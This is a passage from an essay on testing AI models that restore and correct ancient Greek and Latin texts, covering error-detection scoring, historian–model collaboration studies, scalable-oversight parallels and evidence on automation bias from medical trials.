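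The expert's reasoning was sometimes strong. In one passage, the manuscript has the article τό ("the") with a verb meaning "to be deprived of". Psellus normally uses the genitive with this verb, as in one of his letters, so the expert expected τοῦ. The expert looked at the manuscript again and noticed τοῦ in the line above, where τό belonged. A copyist had apparently mixed up the two.

The expert judged 546 of the flagged words to be correct and could not decide about the other 237. These outnumbered the scribal errors by nearly four to one. Brooks and colleagues left the undecided words out of the scoring and added 237 words picked at random from Psellus, which they assumed were correct because real errors are rare.

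They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct word. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best detector used a method called ELECTRA, in which one network replaces words and a second learns to spot the replacements. The next best used Logion's ratio.

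| Kind of error | How the expert confirmed it | ELECTRA | Best detector using Logion's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitisation (42) | Printed edition | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Print (114) | Manuscripts | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Scribal (61) | Reasoning | 0.59 | 0.57 |

ELECTRA's drop from 0.75 to 0.71 could easily be chance. The first score is based on only 42 digitisation errors, so its margin of error is about 0.09 either way, by a standard approximation. The other detector did slightly better on print errors. The drop to 0.59 is probably real, but it could be because scribal errors are harder to detect or because some of the words labelled as scribal errors are correct.

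A rough calculation suggests that bad labels don't fully explain why ELECTRA scored 0.71 on print errors but only 0.59 on scribal errors. If a word labelled as an error is actually correct, a detector should rank it above another correct word about half the time. Suppose ELECTRA is equally good at finding both kinds of error, and a fraction *f* of the scribal labels are wrong. Its score on scribal errors would then be 0.71(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f*. This equals 0.59 when *f* is 0.57, which means about 35 of the 61 labels would have to be wrong. That is a lot for an expert who had already set aside the doubtful cases. There is also good reason to expect scribal errors to be harder to find, because copyists tended to simplify the text and these detectors look for improbable words. Still, the margin of error on 0.59 is about 0.08, and a smaller number of bad labels could explain part of the drop.

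The 90.5 per cent on artificial errors counts how often the altered word ranked as the most suspicious in its paragraph, so it can't be compared directly with the AUROC of 0.57 on real errors. The same experiment ranked the altered word among the ten most suspicious in 97.6 per cent of paragraphs, which would correspond to an AUROC of at least about 0.93. That is far above 0.57, but the test on real errors was also harder in other ways. Logion's ratio had already flagged most of its correct words as suspicious, so the detectors had to separate real errors from convincing false alarms. Brooks and colleagues also kept Psellus out of their models' training, whereas Cowen-Breen and colleagues had adapted theirs to his works.

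Brooks and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with using Logion's ratio to choose the words. The dataset contains only errors that the ratio picked up, and the ratio was set to look for words one letter away from a more probable word. The dataset probably leaves out other copying errors, such as a missing phrase or a substituted word that fitted perfectly. ELECTRA's success is somewhat reassuring, since one might expect a test biased towards the older method to favour it. The dataset can be used to measure how well detectors sort suspicious words, but not how many errors in Psellus's texts they would miss.

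### Sandwiching and easy cases

Researchers on scalable oversight face the same shortage of answer keys. In *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach now called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the results. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult multiple-choice questions did substantially better than either the assistant alone or unaided people.

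Those questions had known answers. If experts have to supply the scores by judgement, sandwiching has the same weakness as the trial on IG II² 116, because it measures agreement with the experts. It also stops working once a model is better than every available expert.

Another approach is to train a model on cases that people can judge and hope that it does well on cases they can't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), tested a version of this. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's error-prone labels, then compared it with the weak model and with a strong model trained on correct labels. They measured how much of the gap between those two it closed. If the weak model gets 60 per cent right, the strong model trained on correct labels 80 and the one trained on weak labels 70, it has closed half the gap. GPT-4, trained on labels from a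 model at the level of GPT-2, performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The paper also warns that a strong model might find human mistakes easier to imitate than a weak model's mistakes. In restoration, the equivalent danger is that a model learns which readings editors like to print.

Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They noted that labels for hard questions tend to contain more mistakes, which is also the worry with the scribal errors in Psellus. Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked questions by how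 thousands of language models had performed on them, and found that training at one difficulty level often helped little at distant levels.

These experiments, too, covered only hard questions with known answers. A scribal error with no better manuscript to confirm it may not be a very hard case, but its label would still be uncertain.

The Psellus data would allow a version of sandwiching that uses manuscripts to check human judgment. A philologist who had not seen the labels could judge the 114 print errors, mixed with correct words, by reasoning alone. Comparing those judgments with the manuscripts would show how often the reasoning was right, and so roughly how far to trust the 61 scribal labels. The estimate might be too generous, because a modern editor's misreading could be easier to spot than a mistake by a copyist who knew Greek well.

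## What happened when experts worked with a restoration model

These tests score a model or an expert working alone, but a historian who uses a model reads its suggestions, compares them with what she knows and then decides. Since 2019, researchers have run a handful of experiments on how well this works. Most are small, and the most widely quoted result comes from two graduate students.

### Two students and a list of twenty

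The earliest experiment compared people with a model but did not let them work together. Assael, Sommerschield and Prag (2019), in *Restoring ancient text using deep learning*, asked two doctoral students with expertise in epigraphy to fill artificial gaps of one to ten letters in Greek inscriptions. The students could search the training texts of Pythia, Ithaca's predecessor, for parallels. They averaged 50 restorations in two hours, or less than two and a half minutes per gap. Their character error rate was 57.3 per cent, against 30.1 per cent for Pythia. Even a basic language model trained on the same inscriptions did slightly better than the students, at 52.7 per cent, so beating them is weak evidence that Pythia has expert skill.

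Assael and colleagues tested the restoration model Ithaca with two graduate students of ancient history who had seven years of training. The students first restored texts on their own, at a rate of about 50 in two hours. They also restored texts using a ranked list of Ithaca's 20 best suggestions for each gap.

| | Exactly right | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
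| Ithaca's first suggestion | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Students with Ithaca's list | 71.7% | 18.3% |

Most of this improvement didn't require a historian's judgement. A student who always copied Ithaca's first suggestion, without reading the inscription, could have expected to score about 62 per cent, so copying would account for roughly 36 of the 46 points the students gained. The other ten came from students rejecting some of Ithaca's first suggestions and choosing better ones, presumably from further down the list. In Ithaca's main test, the list contained the right answer 78.3 per cent of the time, so the students seem to have missed few of the correct answers on it.

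The students' ten-point lead over Ithaca is also the least certain part of the result. If each student made about 50 restorations with the list, their score with it has a margin of error of about nine points. Their improvement over working unaided is far too large to be luck, but their lead over Ithaca could be much smaller than ten points. If they saw the same gaps in both rounds, they might also have done a little better the second time even without the list.

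Assael and colleagues warn against treating the experiment as a direct contest between historians and machine learning, since Ithaca can't use an inscription's historical and material context. They rate the two students above the average ancient historian but below the few established specialists. Later citations can easily omit these details. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (Vidal-Gorène, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) states that Ithaca raised "historians' restoration accuracy" from 25 to 72 per cent, but does not mention that the historians were two students. The original paper's abstract also uses the word "historians".

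### Five more gaps out of 48

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested Logion with a specialist instead. Johannes Haubold is a professional philologist who had already emended the text of Psellus. They hid whole words in 48 passages by Psellus, averaging 234 words each, and left gaps of three to ten letters. Haubold knew which work each passage came from and could search the rest of Greek literature for parallels.

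For each gap, he gave his own answer before seeing anything from the model. He then looked at Logion's ten best suggestions, with their probabilities, and kept his answer or changed it. The work took seven hours, or nearly nine minutes per gap, which the researchers consider fast for a philologist. They counted only exact matches as correct.

| | Right, out of 48 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Logion's first suggestion | 28 | 58.3% |
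| Haubold before seeing the list | 31 | 64.6% |
| Either of Logion's first two suggestions | 34 | 70.8% |
| Haubold after seeing the list | 36 | 75.0% |
| Any of Logion's ten suggestions | 41 | 85.4% |

If Haubold had taken Logion's first suggestion every time, he would have ended up with three fewer right answers than he began with. His improvement came entirely from choosing when to change his answers and what to change them to.

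But a net gain of five is small. Haubold may have corrected five answers and spoiled none, or corrected seven and spoiled two. If seeing the list were as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, five corrections out of five changes would happen by chance one time in 32, and at least seven out of nine about one time in eleven. The list probably did help him, but 48 gaps are too few to tell by how much. Even if he spoiled nothing, the long-run gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 gaps in every hundred.

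Haubold also missed several right answers on the list. It contained the right words for 41 gaps, and he finished with 36 correct. If all 36 of his correct answers were on the list, he passed over the right one in five gaps. If he found some of them without the list's help, he passed over more, up to twelve. Had he always recognised the right answer, he would have filled at least ten more gaps correctly than on his first attempt, so he got at most half of the available benefit.

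One person's result is a poor guide to how other philologists would do, and Haubold is an unusual test subject because he helped develop Logion. He may have been more willing than most to trust it, or better at spotting its weak suggestions. His earlier work on Psellus could also have made Logion look less useful, since any passage he remembered would raise his first score and leave less room to improve.

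### Parallels as well as answers

The largest of these experiments used Aeneas, the Latin model. According to DeepMind, 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions worked on 60 texts that the developers had kept for testing. They first restored each text, dated it and identified its place of origin on their own, then repeated the tasks with either parallels that Aeneas had retrieved or both the parallels and its predictions. Trevor Evans, an ancient historian at Macquarie University, writes in his review of the research, *AI for the ancient world* (2025), that the participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit.

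ZME Science reports that the historians' character error rate in restoration was 39 per cent when they worked alone and 21 per cent with Aeneas's predictions, which was also lower than Aeneas's own rate. Their confidence rose by 44 per cent. According to Evans, they found the parallels useful as a starting point for research in 90 per cent of cases, and historians with Aeneas were also better than either alone at identifying where an inscription came from. For dates, he gives only Aeneas's own result, which was an average of 13 years from the dates historians had assigned.

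This study had 23 participants, so it provides much better evidence than the earlier studies did that a range of specialists can benefit. But it shares a weakness with the Logion test. The historians always worked alone first, so a second look alone could have helped them on their second attempt. A control group that spent the same extra time with an ordinary database would have shown how much of the improvement came from Aeneas. The rise in confidence is harder to interpret than the fall in errors, because people can also become more confident in wrong answers.

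The design's most useful feature is that it treats parallels and predictions as different kinds of help. A historian can look up a parallel, check its date and region, and use it in an argument, whereas a prediction gives her an answer with much less to support it. One participant told DeepMind that the parallels had "completely changed my perception of the inscription". Another, quoted by ZME Science, had limited their own search to one set of inscriptions and found the wider range of parallels helpful.

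Evans also values the parallels most. The study's most striking figure is the fall in restoration errors, but he thinks gap-filling "probably has the least practical value for research", because it is speculative restoration and can mislead the unwary just as a human editor's speculation can. Historians would still have to check the results against standard reference works and, where possible, images or the original object.

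The developers never claimed that historians should accept the predictions as they stand. In the University of Oxford's announcement of *Aeneas*, Jonathan Prag, a historian on the project, says that answers in this field "are not black and white". The case for collaboration is that people and models are good at different things. Assael and colleagues point out that epigraphers rely on memory and on text searches, which can miss a relevant parallel if its wording differs slightly from the query. A model can draw on patterns in tens of thousands of inscriptions, while the historian can judge whether a suggestion suits the stone and the occasion. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Jackie Baines and Edward Ross, two classicists at the University of Reading, say they think such tools can take over much of the time-consuming work and leave researchers more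 time to draw connections.

### When a pair does better than either alone

In other fields, people who work with AI often do worse than the AI would have done without them. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people. It also did better at creating content than at making decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

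In a medical trial, doctors got almost no benefit from having access to a model that scored higher than they did. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

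Haubold's result fits the general pattern, because he began slightly ahead of Logion, but the students' result does not. Ithaca was far better than they were, so one would expect them to lower its score, but they raised it. That may be partly luck, given the margin of error. A better explanation may be that Ithaca gave them 20 answers to compare, whereas people in many of the pooled experiments saw a single recommendation to follow or reject. It is much easier to see that a word fits a sentence than to think of the word, so a student who would never have come up with a rare formula may still recognise it.

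If that explanation is right, the benefit should shrink when several suggestions fit equally well. A list for the Erythrae decree might include both "generals" and "prytaneis". The students would have no better way to choose between them than Rhodes and Osborne had.

### Why few scholars use Ithaca

Ithaca can nearly triple a historian's accuracy, and it reached the front page of *Nature* in March 2022. But Graziosi observes in the volume by Battezzato and colleagues that it has not become part of professional scholars' regular work. She doesn't blame conservatism, because scholars who restore texts will take up any method that proves useful. Editors already use searchable databases to check their conjectures, for example. She argues that adoption should count as a measure of success alongside accuracy scores.

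Graziosi sees two obstacles. Scholars need convincing that the suggestions are good enough to justify changing how they work, and neither Ithaca nor Logion was easy to use without training in computing. She would improve the suggestions first, because if an easy-to-use tool gives poor results, scholars may conclude that AI in general has little to offer them.

She also objects to using students as the human benchmark, since they are still learning. She doesn't think replacing them with a famous epigrapher would solve the problem, because the study of ancient texts has no equivalent of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion whom IBM's Deep Blue beat in 1997. The work is too varied and subjective for a single ranking, so she wants many experts to try the models.

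This objection is strong against the claim that machines restore texts better than historians do. It is weaker against the claim that a list of suggestions helps, because that claim compares people's aided work with their own unaided work. The objection also applies to Graziosi's own project, whose gap-filling test relied on one expert. Adoption is also an imperfect measure, since Graziosi gives no count of users and scholars might choose a tool for its ease or speed rather than its accuracy.

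The newest version from DeepMind links Ithaca and Aeneas to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so that historians can query them in ordinary language without writing code. Durham University (2026) announced in July that its researchers had helped to make the link. *Conversing with antiquity*, by Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael, presents three case studies. In one, the system dates and places a lead tablet from Bath on which a woman called Basilia cursed whoever had stolen her silver ring. It also produces an explanation that the three writers say "begins to resemble a piece of epigraphic commentary".

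Sommerschield, a historian who has co-led all of these projects, worked on the case studies herself. They show well what the system can do for someone who helped build it, but they don't measure whether other historians get more answers right with it. A fluent commentary could help a historian find a mistake in the attribution or make her less likely to look for one. Only a controlled comparison could separate the two effects.

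GPT-5 did worse than Ithaca, which suggested that general-purpose models need this kind of specialist help, and a later comparison suggests the same. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) compared several general-purpose models with a new model of the same name as the paper, which they had trained on about 600 million words of Greek. The test used 200 artificial gaps of up to 20 letters in documentary papyri, which are everyday texts such as receipts, letters and census returns. With every gap length weighted equally, Apollo Restore's first suggestion was right 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 per cent for GPT-5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

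Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, tested both specialised and general-purpose models on medieval Latin documents written by notaries in Bologna. The documents had never been public, so no model could have seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can assist palaeographers but cannot fully automate restoration. Performance varied greatly depending on the part of the document and whether the model was given the length of the gap.

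### Real gaps, with editors as the standard

All the accuracy gains described so far, including those outside philology, were measured on questions whose answers the researchers knew. For Ithaca, Logion and Aeneas, the questions used masked text, which may be easier to restore than text that is really lost. McGovern and colleagues also wanted to know how their model would do on real gaps. Since they had no correct answers to check against, they asked 20 professional papyrologists, epigraphers and philologists for their opinions.

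In the first part of the study, the scholars saw each gap with the three best suggestions from Apollo Restore and the three best from an older model, shuffled and unlabelled. They made 696 judgements. For documentary papyri, they preferred Apollo Restore's reading 59.0 per cent of the time and the reading from Cullhed's model 13.8 per cent; the rest were ties. For inscriptions, they preferred Apollo Restore 57.6 per cent of the time and Ithaca 28.3 per cent. Scholars who judged the same papyri mostly agreed, which suggests that they shared a standard of plausibility but doesn't show that the readings they preferred were the original ones.

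In the second part, the scholars compared Apollo Restore's first suggestion with an editor's published restoration, again without labels, and only where the two differed. On documentary papyri, they preferred the editor's version in 55.2 per cent of cases and the model's in 16.0 per cent, and rated the two as equal in 20.7 per cent. Unlike the trial on IG II² 116, this test allowed the model's restoration to be judged better than the editor's.

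McGovern and colleagues summarise the result more favourably, writing that the scholars judged the model at least as good as human restorers in 77 per cent of cases. The scholars never judged most of those cases. The figure includes the 63 per cent of gaps where Apollo Restore gave the same reading as the editor, even if both made the same mistake. The scholars rated the model's version as better or equal in 36.7 per cent of the other gaps, which adds about 14 points. By the same calculation, scholars would prefer the editor's reading in about 20 of every 100 gaps and the model's in about 6.

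These comparisons also leave out gaps that editors could not fill. In the Bologna documents, palaeographers had restored only about half of the damaged places. Where they could estimate a gap's length but not restore its words, the median length was nine letters, compared with six for the gaps they restored. Historians have the most reason to ask a model for help with the gaps that editors left open, but those gaps have no published restoration to compare the model's answer with.

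McGovern and colleagues then timed papyrologists and epigraphers as they restored short texts, half with the model and half with only a database search. Nobody restored the same text both ways, so earlier attempts couldn't make the aided ones faster. People took an average of 1.3 minutes less per text with the model, but they were faster with it on only 11 of the 20 texts. A coin tossed 20 times would land heads at least 11 times in about 40% of trials, so a few large savings may explain the lower average.

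The examples of missed restorations are more persuasive. A tax receipt of AD 65 from Berenike, a port in Roman Egypt, is missing the issuer's name at one point, but a man called Germanos signed it, so the missing name is very probably his. Three of the four experts working without the model failed to restore the name, while both experts with the model succeeded. Across this and two other examples, one of eight unaided attempts produced the published restoration, compared with all six aided ones. McGovern and colleagues picked these examples, so the difference is probably larger than usual, but the examples show how a list can remind a hurried expert of something the text already supports.

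A list of suggestions may also encourage people to fill gaps that they should leave alone. McGovern and colleagues infer that scholars become more confident that they can restore a passage when they have suggestions to choose from. This confidence helps when the evidence is sufficient, as it was for Germanos. When the evidence is insufficient, the expert is right to leave a blank, but an experiment that scores people against published restorations would count the blank as a failure.

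The scholars did not accept everything the model suggested. Two epigraphers noticed that Apollo Restore tended to fill inscriptions with words more typical of papyri, and that it misread a word for street paving as bedding. Specialist knowledge also mattered in the study's most ambitious example, a philosophical work on a papyrus roll from Herculaneum. The eruption of Vesuvius carbonised the roll in AD 79, and researchers recently unrolled it digitally to read it.

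For one damaged sentence, the editors had suggested either "we are by nature base" or "to do as is in our nature". Apollo Restore's first suggestion was ποικίλως, which gives "we are by nature diverse". McGovern and colleagues considered this plausible, since the word and its relatives occur 44 times in the Herculaneum papyri. But the grammar was still awkward, and the editors had noted that a nearby τά ("the", in the plural) might really be τό (the singular). With that letter changed, the model ranked "to do as is in our nature" first. McGovern and colleagues checked the images of the papyrus, judged that they strongly supported τό, and preferred the editors' wording to the model's original suggestion.

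## How a machine's suggestion sways the expert, and how to limit it

McGovern and colleagues could choose between two versions of the Herculaneum sentence because they went back to the images of the papyrus. Scholars don't always do this, and a misreading can then pass from one edition to the next even when no AI is involved.

The *Hellenica Oxyrhynchia* is a history of Greece by an unknown author, preserved on papyri from Egypt. The top of one column, which describes two political factions at Thebes, is badly damaged. In *Hellenica Oxyrhynchia, Col. XIII (G-H), 1-5*, Beresford examined the papyrus in the British Library and concluded that the later editions had all followed the first, repeating six misread letters and four mistakes in the text supplied for the gaps. In one line, editors had printed a verb meaning "they preferred", which requires a pi. Beresford found no pi anywhere on the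 papyrus with a right leg shaped like the surviving trace, and the next letter, an eta, would have had to be impossibly small. Beresford reads a plainer verb, "they adopted", though parts of the new text also depend on tiny specks of ink.

Beresford doesn't explain why the editors agreed. Some may have reprinted the text without looking at the papyrus, while others may have looked and seen the letters they expected. Checking the papyrus would help the first group, but the second would have to check it before reading the earlier edition. An AI model's suggestion could mislead an editor in either way.

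### Bias or good sense?

In anchoring, a suggestion that a person has already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent, although the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

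Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it can make people act on a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem the system failed to flag. An editor using Logion might accept a bad correction, or might skim past a corrupt word because the model had not flagged it. The second mistake is harder to catch because nothing on the screen draws attention to the word.

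But following advice is often sensible. Collins criticises a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who told people that an AI system was 85 per cent accurate when its real accuracy in the main task was about 60 per cent, so people who followed its mistakes were using the information they had been given. Collins also noticed that whatever made people follow fewer wrong predictions made them follow fewer right ones too. He thinks people give good advice too little weight more often than too much.

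A historian is therefore justified in moving towards the estimate of a model that is usually more accurate than she is, even if the model is wrong that time. She makes a mistake when she gives its advice more weight than its record on similar questions supports, but for lost text there is no such record.

### Measuring the pull

For dates and other numbers, researchers use a measure called weight of advice:

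weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a historian dates an inscription to AD 150, sees a model's estimate of 210 and settles on 195. She has moved 45 of the 60 years towards the model's estimate, so her score is 0.75. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it completely scores 1. If her first estimate matches the model's, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

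In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The study used a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.51. This version divides the size of the expert's change by the sum of that size and the remaining distance from the advice, so it ignores the direction of the change. If the model suggested 210, a historian who moved from 150 to 165 would score 0.25, but so would one who moved from 150 to 120, away from the advice. The original formula gives 0.25 and −0.5.

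Neither version measures whether a revision made the estimate more accurate. The historian who settled on AD 195 scores 0.75 whether the inscription dates from 200, in which case she improved her estimate, or from 140, in which case she made it worse.

How much weight the historian should give the model's advice depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and neither tends to date inscriptions too early or too late, the weight that works best on average is *h*² / (*h*² + *m*²), where *h* and *m* are the typical sizes of the historian's and the model's errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are typically twice as large as the model's, it is 0.8, so 0.75 is about right. If the model's errors are twice as large as hers, it is only 0.2. Researchers can estimate *h* and *m* only from inscriptions whose dates they already know.

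Restorations need a different measure, because there is no halfway point between "generals" and "prytaneis". Researchers can instead count right and wrong answers with and without the model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives enough detail to fill in such a table for 5,264 diagnoses:

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
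| Right without AI | 4,327 | 32 |
| Wrong without AI | 477 | 428 |

AI seems to have turned very few right answers into wrong ones, but it had few chances to, because the model was wrong in only 120 of these cases. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist using AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. The pathologists had also been wrong without AI in 81 of those 93, so in the other 12 they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. Those 81 errors mean that at most 39 of their unaided answers in the 120 cases were right, so they gave up at least 31 per cent of their right answers for the model's wrong ones. A table like this for Haubold's test with Logion would show whether he gave up any right answers while making his net gain of five.

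The table also depends on the answer key. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. When the students' answers were scored against the labels in a public database, seeing the AI system's answer corrected 184 of them and spoiled 59. But a panel of radiologists judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to label. On those images, scoring against the database made the system seem to correct 116 answers and spoil only 26. When answers on the other 27 images were scored against the panel's labels, the system corrected 61 and spoiled 40.

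The system had learned from the same database's labels, so it could pull students towards those labels even where specialists saw no clear answer. The panel isn't a perfect standard either, since its members often disagreed. Still, a restoration model trained on editors' restorations could produce the same illusion if researchers scored its users' answers against those editors' restorations.

### Testing without an answer key

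Researchers can measure how strongly a suggestion sways experts without knowing the true text if they plant suggestions they know are wrong. This is easy with masked text. For a real gap, they need a word that the physical evidence rules out, such as one that is a letter too long for a line of known length. The word must still be plausible, or the test will show only that experts reject nonsense. Researchers must also tell participants afterwards which suggestions were planted, so that no planted suggestion ends up in an edition of the text.

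Another method is to randomly vary what each expert sees. Suppose half of a group of epigraphers see "generals" at the top of the list for the Erythrae decree and half see "prytaneis". If 70 per cent of the first half choose "generals" and only 40 per cent of the second half do, the order of the list has shifted the share choosing "generals" by 30 percentage points. Both halves read the same decree, so the difference can't come from the evidence.

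Collins's objection applies here too, because epigraphers who think the order reflects a good model's judgement are reasonable to follow it. The researchers could warn the epigraphers that some lists have been altered, but the warning might make them more suspicious than usual.

### Experts given wrong advice

Most of the good experiments come from radiology, where researchers can often establish the right answer by other means. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known older one, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per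 cent among very experienced ones.

In July 2026 Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study used 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI system missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Their search changed too, as they looked at those images less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

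Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included checking AI output. They each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. If the unaltered suggestions helped both groups equally, the gap on the three altered cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model.

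Experience can help experts resist a machine's false suggestions, but not reliably. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, showed nine radiologists brain scans, half of which had false AI marks for aneurysms (bulges in arteries). The three least experienced radiologists were certain that no aneurysm was present 63 per cent of the time without the marks, but 23 per cent of the time with them. The three most experienced were certain 63 per cent of the time with or without the marks.

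These studies don't show how often philologists would be misled. The experimenters chose high error rates, and a radiologist has minutes for a decision that may take an editor days. But a radiologist may later learn from a biopsy that the machine was wrong and trust it less next time, while an editor who accepts a false restoration will probably never find out.

### Judging before looking

The most obvious safeguard is for experts to write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Beresford did something like this with the *Hellenica* papyrus. The initial transcription included an odd spelling, *zm* where Greek normally has *sm*, before Beresford knew of any parallels. Several turned up later, including seven in an inscription of roughly the same date. These parallels support the reading well because they could not have influenced it.

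According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to their own answer first, or withholding information from them, has reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. But the same review cites a study in which three measures of this general kind failed with 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

Giving their own rating before seeing the AI system's did little to protect six radiologists from its errors in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, an experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI system's ratings by one category. Radiologists who saw the wrong rating first followed it in 36.1 per cent of cases. When they gave their own rating first, they switched from a correct rating to the wrong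 one in 33.9 per cent.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, also found no significant difference between using AI as a first opinion and as a second. Both did better than using ordinary reference works, by 9.9 percentage points for the first opinion and 6.8 for the second. The trial measured overall accuracy but not resistance to planted errors.

People may also stick with an answer because they have written it down. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, list "self-anchoring" among the biases they identified in four medical studies with 330 clinicians.

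Judging first is still worthwhile for restorations, mainly because calculating a weight of advice or filling in the four-way table requires a record of the first answer. It adds little work for an editor, who has to study the passage anyway. "No restoration" should count as an answer, so that the record shows when a suggestion led her to fill a gap she would have left open.

A delay is a milder version of the same safeguard. The editor works on the passage for a day or a week before she can open the model's list, but she doesn't have to commit to a reading first. *From Tool to Teammate* did not test such a delay, and the evidence for it is indirect. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts only ten seconds for half of the images, and reliance on the AI system rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates, but the resulting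 errors were larger under pressure. This suggests that hurrying does harm, but it doesn't show that waiting helps. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) asked ophthalmologists about three ways of reducing bias, and their paper's title, *If I Had All the Time in the World*, suggests that doctors may find any delay impractical, but editors of inscriptions usually have time to wait.

### Parallels, lists and objections

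A model can also show parallels without showing its prediction, as Aeneas did for some of the historians who tested it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a restoration against parallels should take less effort than restoring the text when the parallels are short and well published, but not when each one is a damaged text with its own disputed restorations.

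Parallels can anchor people too. If the model retrieves ten decrees proposed by generals and none proposed by prytaneis, it has in effect made a prediction. The historian should therefore run her own search as well, although this takes up some of the time the model saved.

Pesapane and colleagues also tested heatmaps as supporting evidence. These highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI system, much as Ithaca's maps highlight influential words. With heatmaps, the two rates of following wrong advice fell to about 17 per cent. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

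Showing several candidates worked well for the students who used Ithaca, but it may not protect people from bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. The AI system's advice on these cases was often poor.

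| Advice shown | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Treatments to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only clear difference was between showing doctors one recommendation and showing them treatments to avoid, and no kind of advice was significantly better or worse than none. Even so, a list of options was no better than a single recommendation. Doctors who saw one poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. Kotwick and Haubold did much the same with Aristotle's "causes" when they accepted Logion's flag of a possible error, rejected its correction and found their own.

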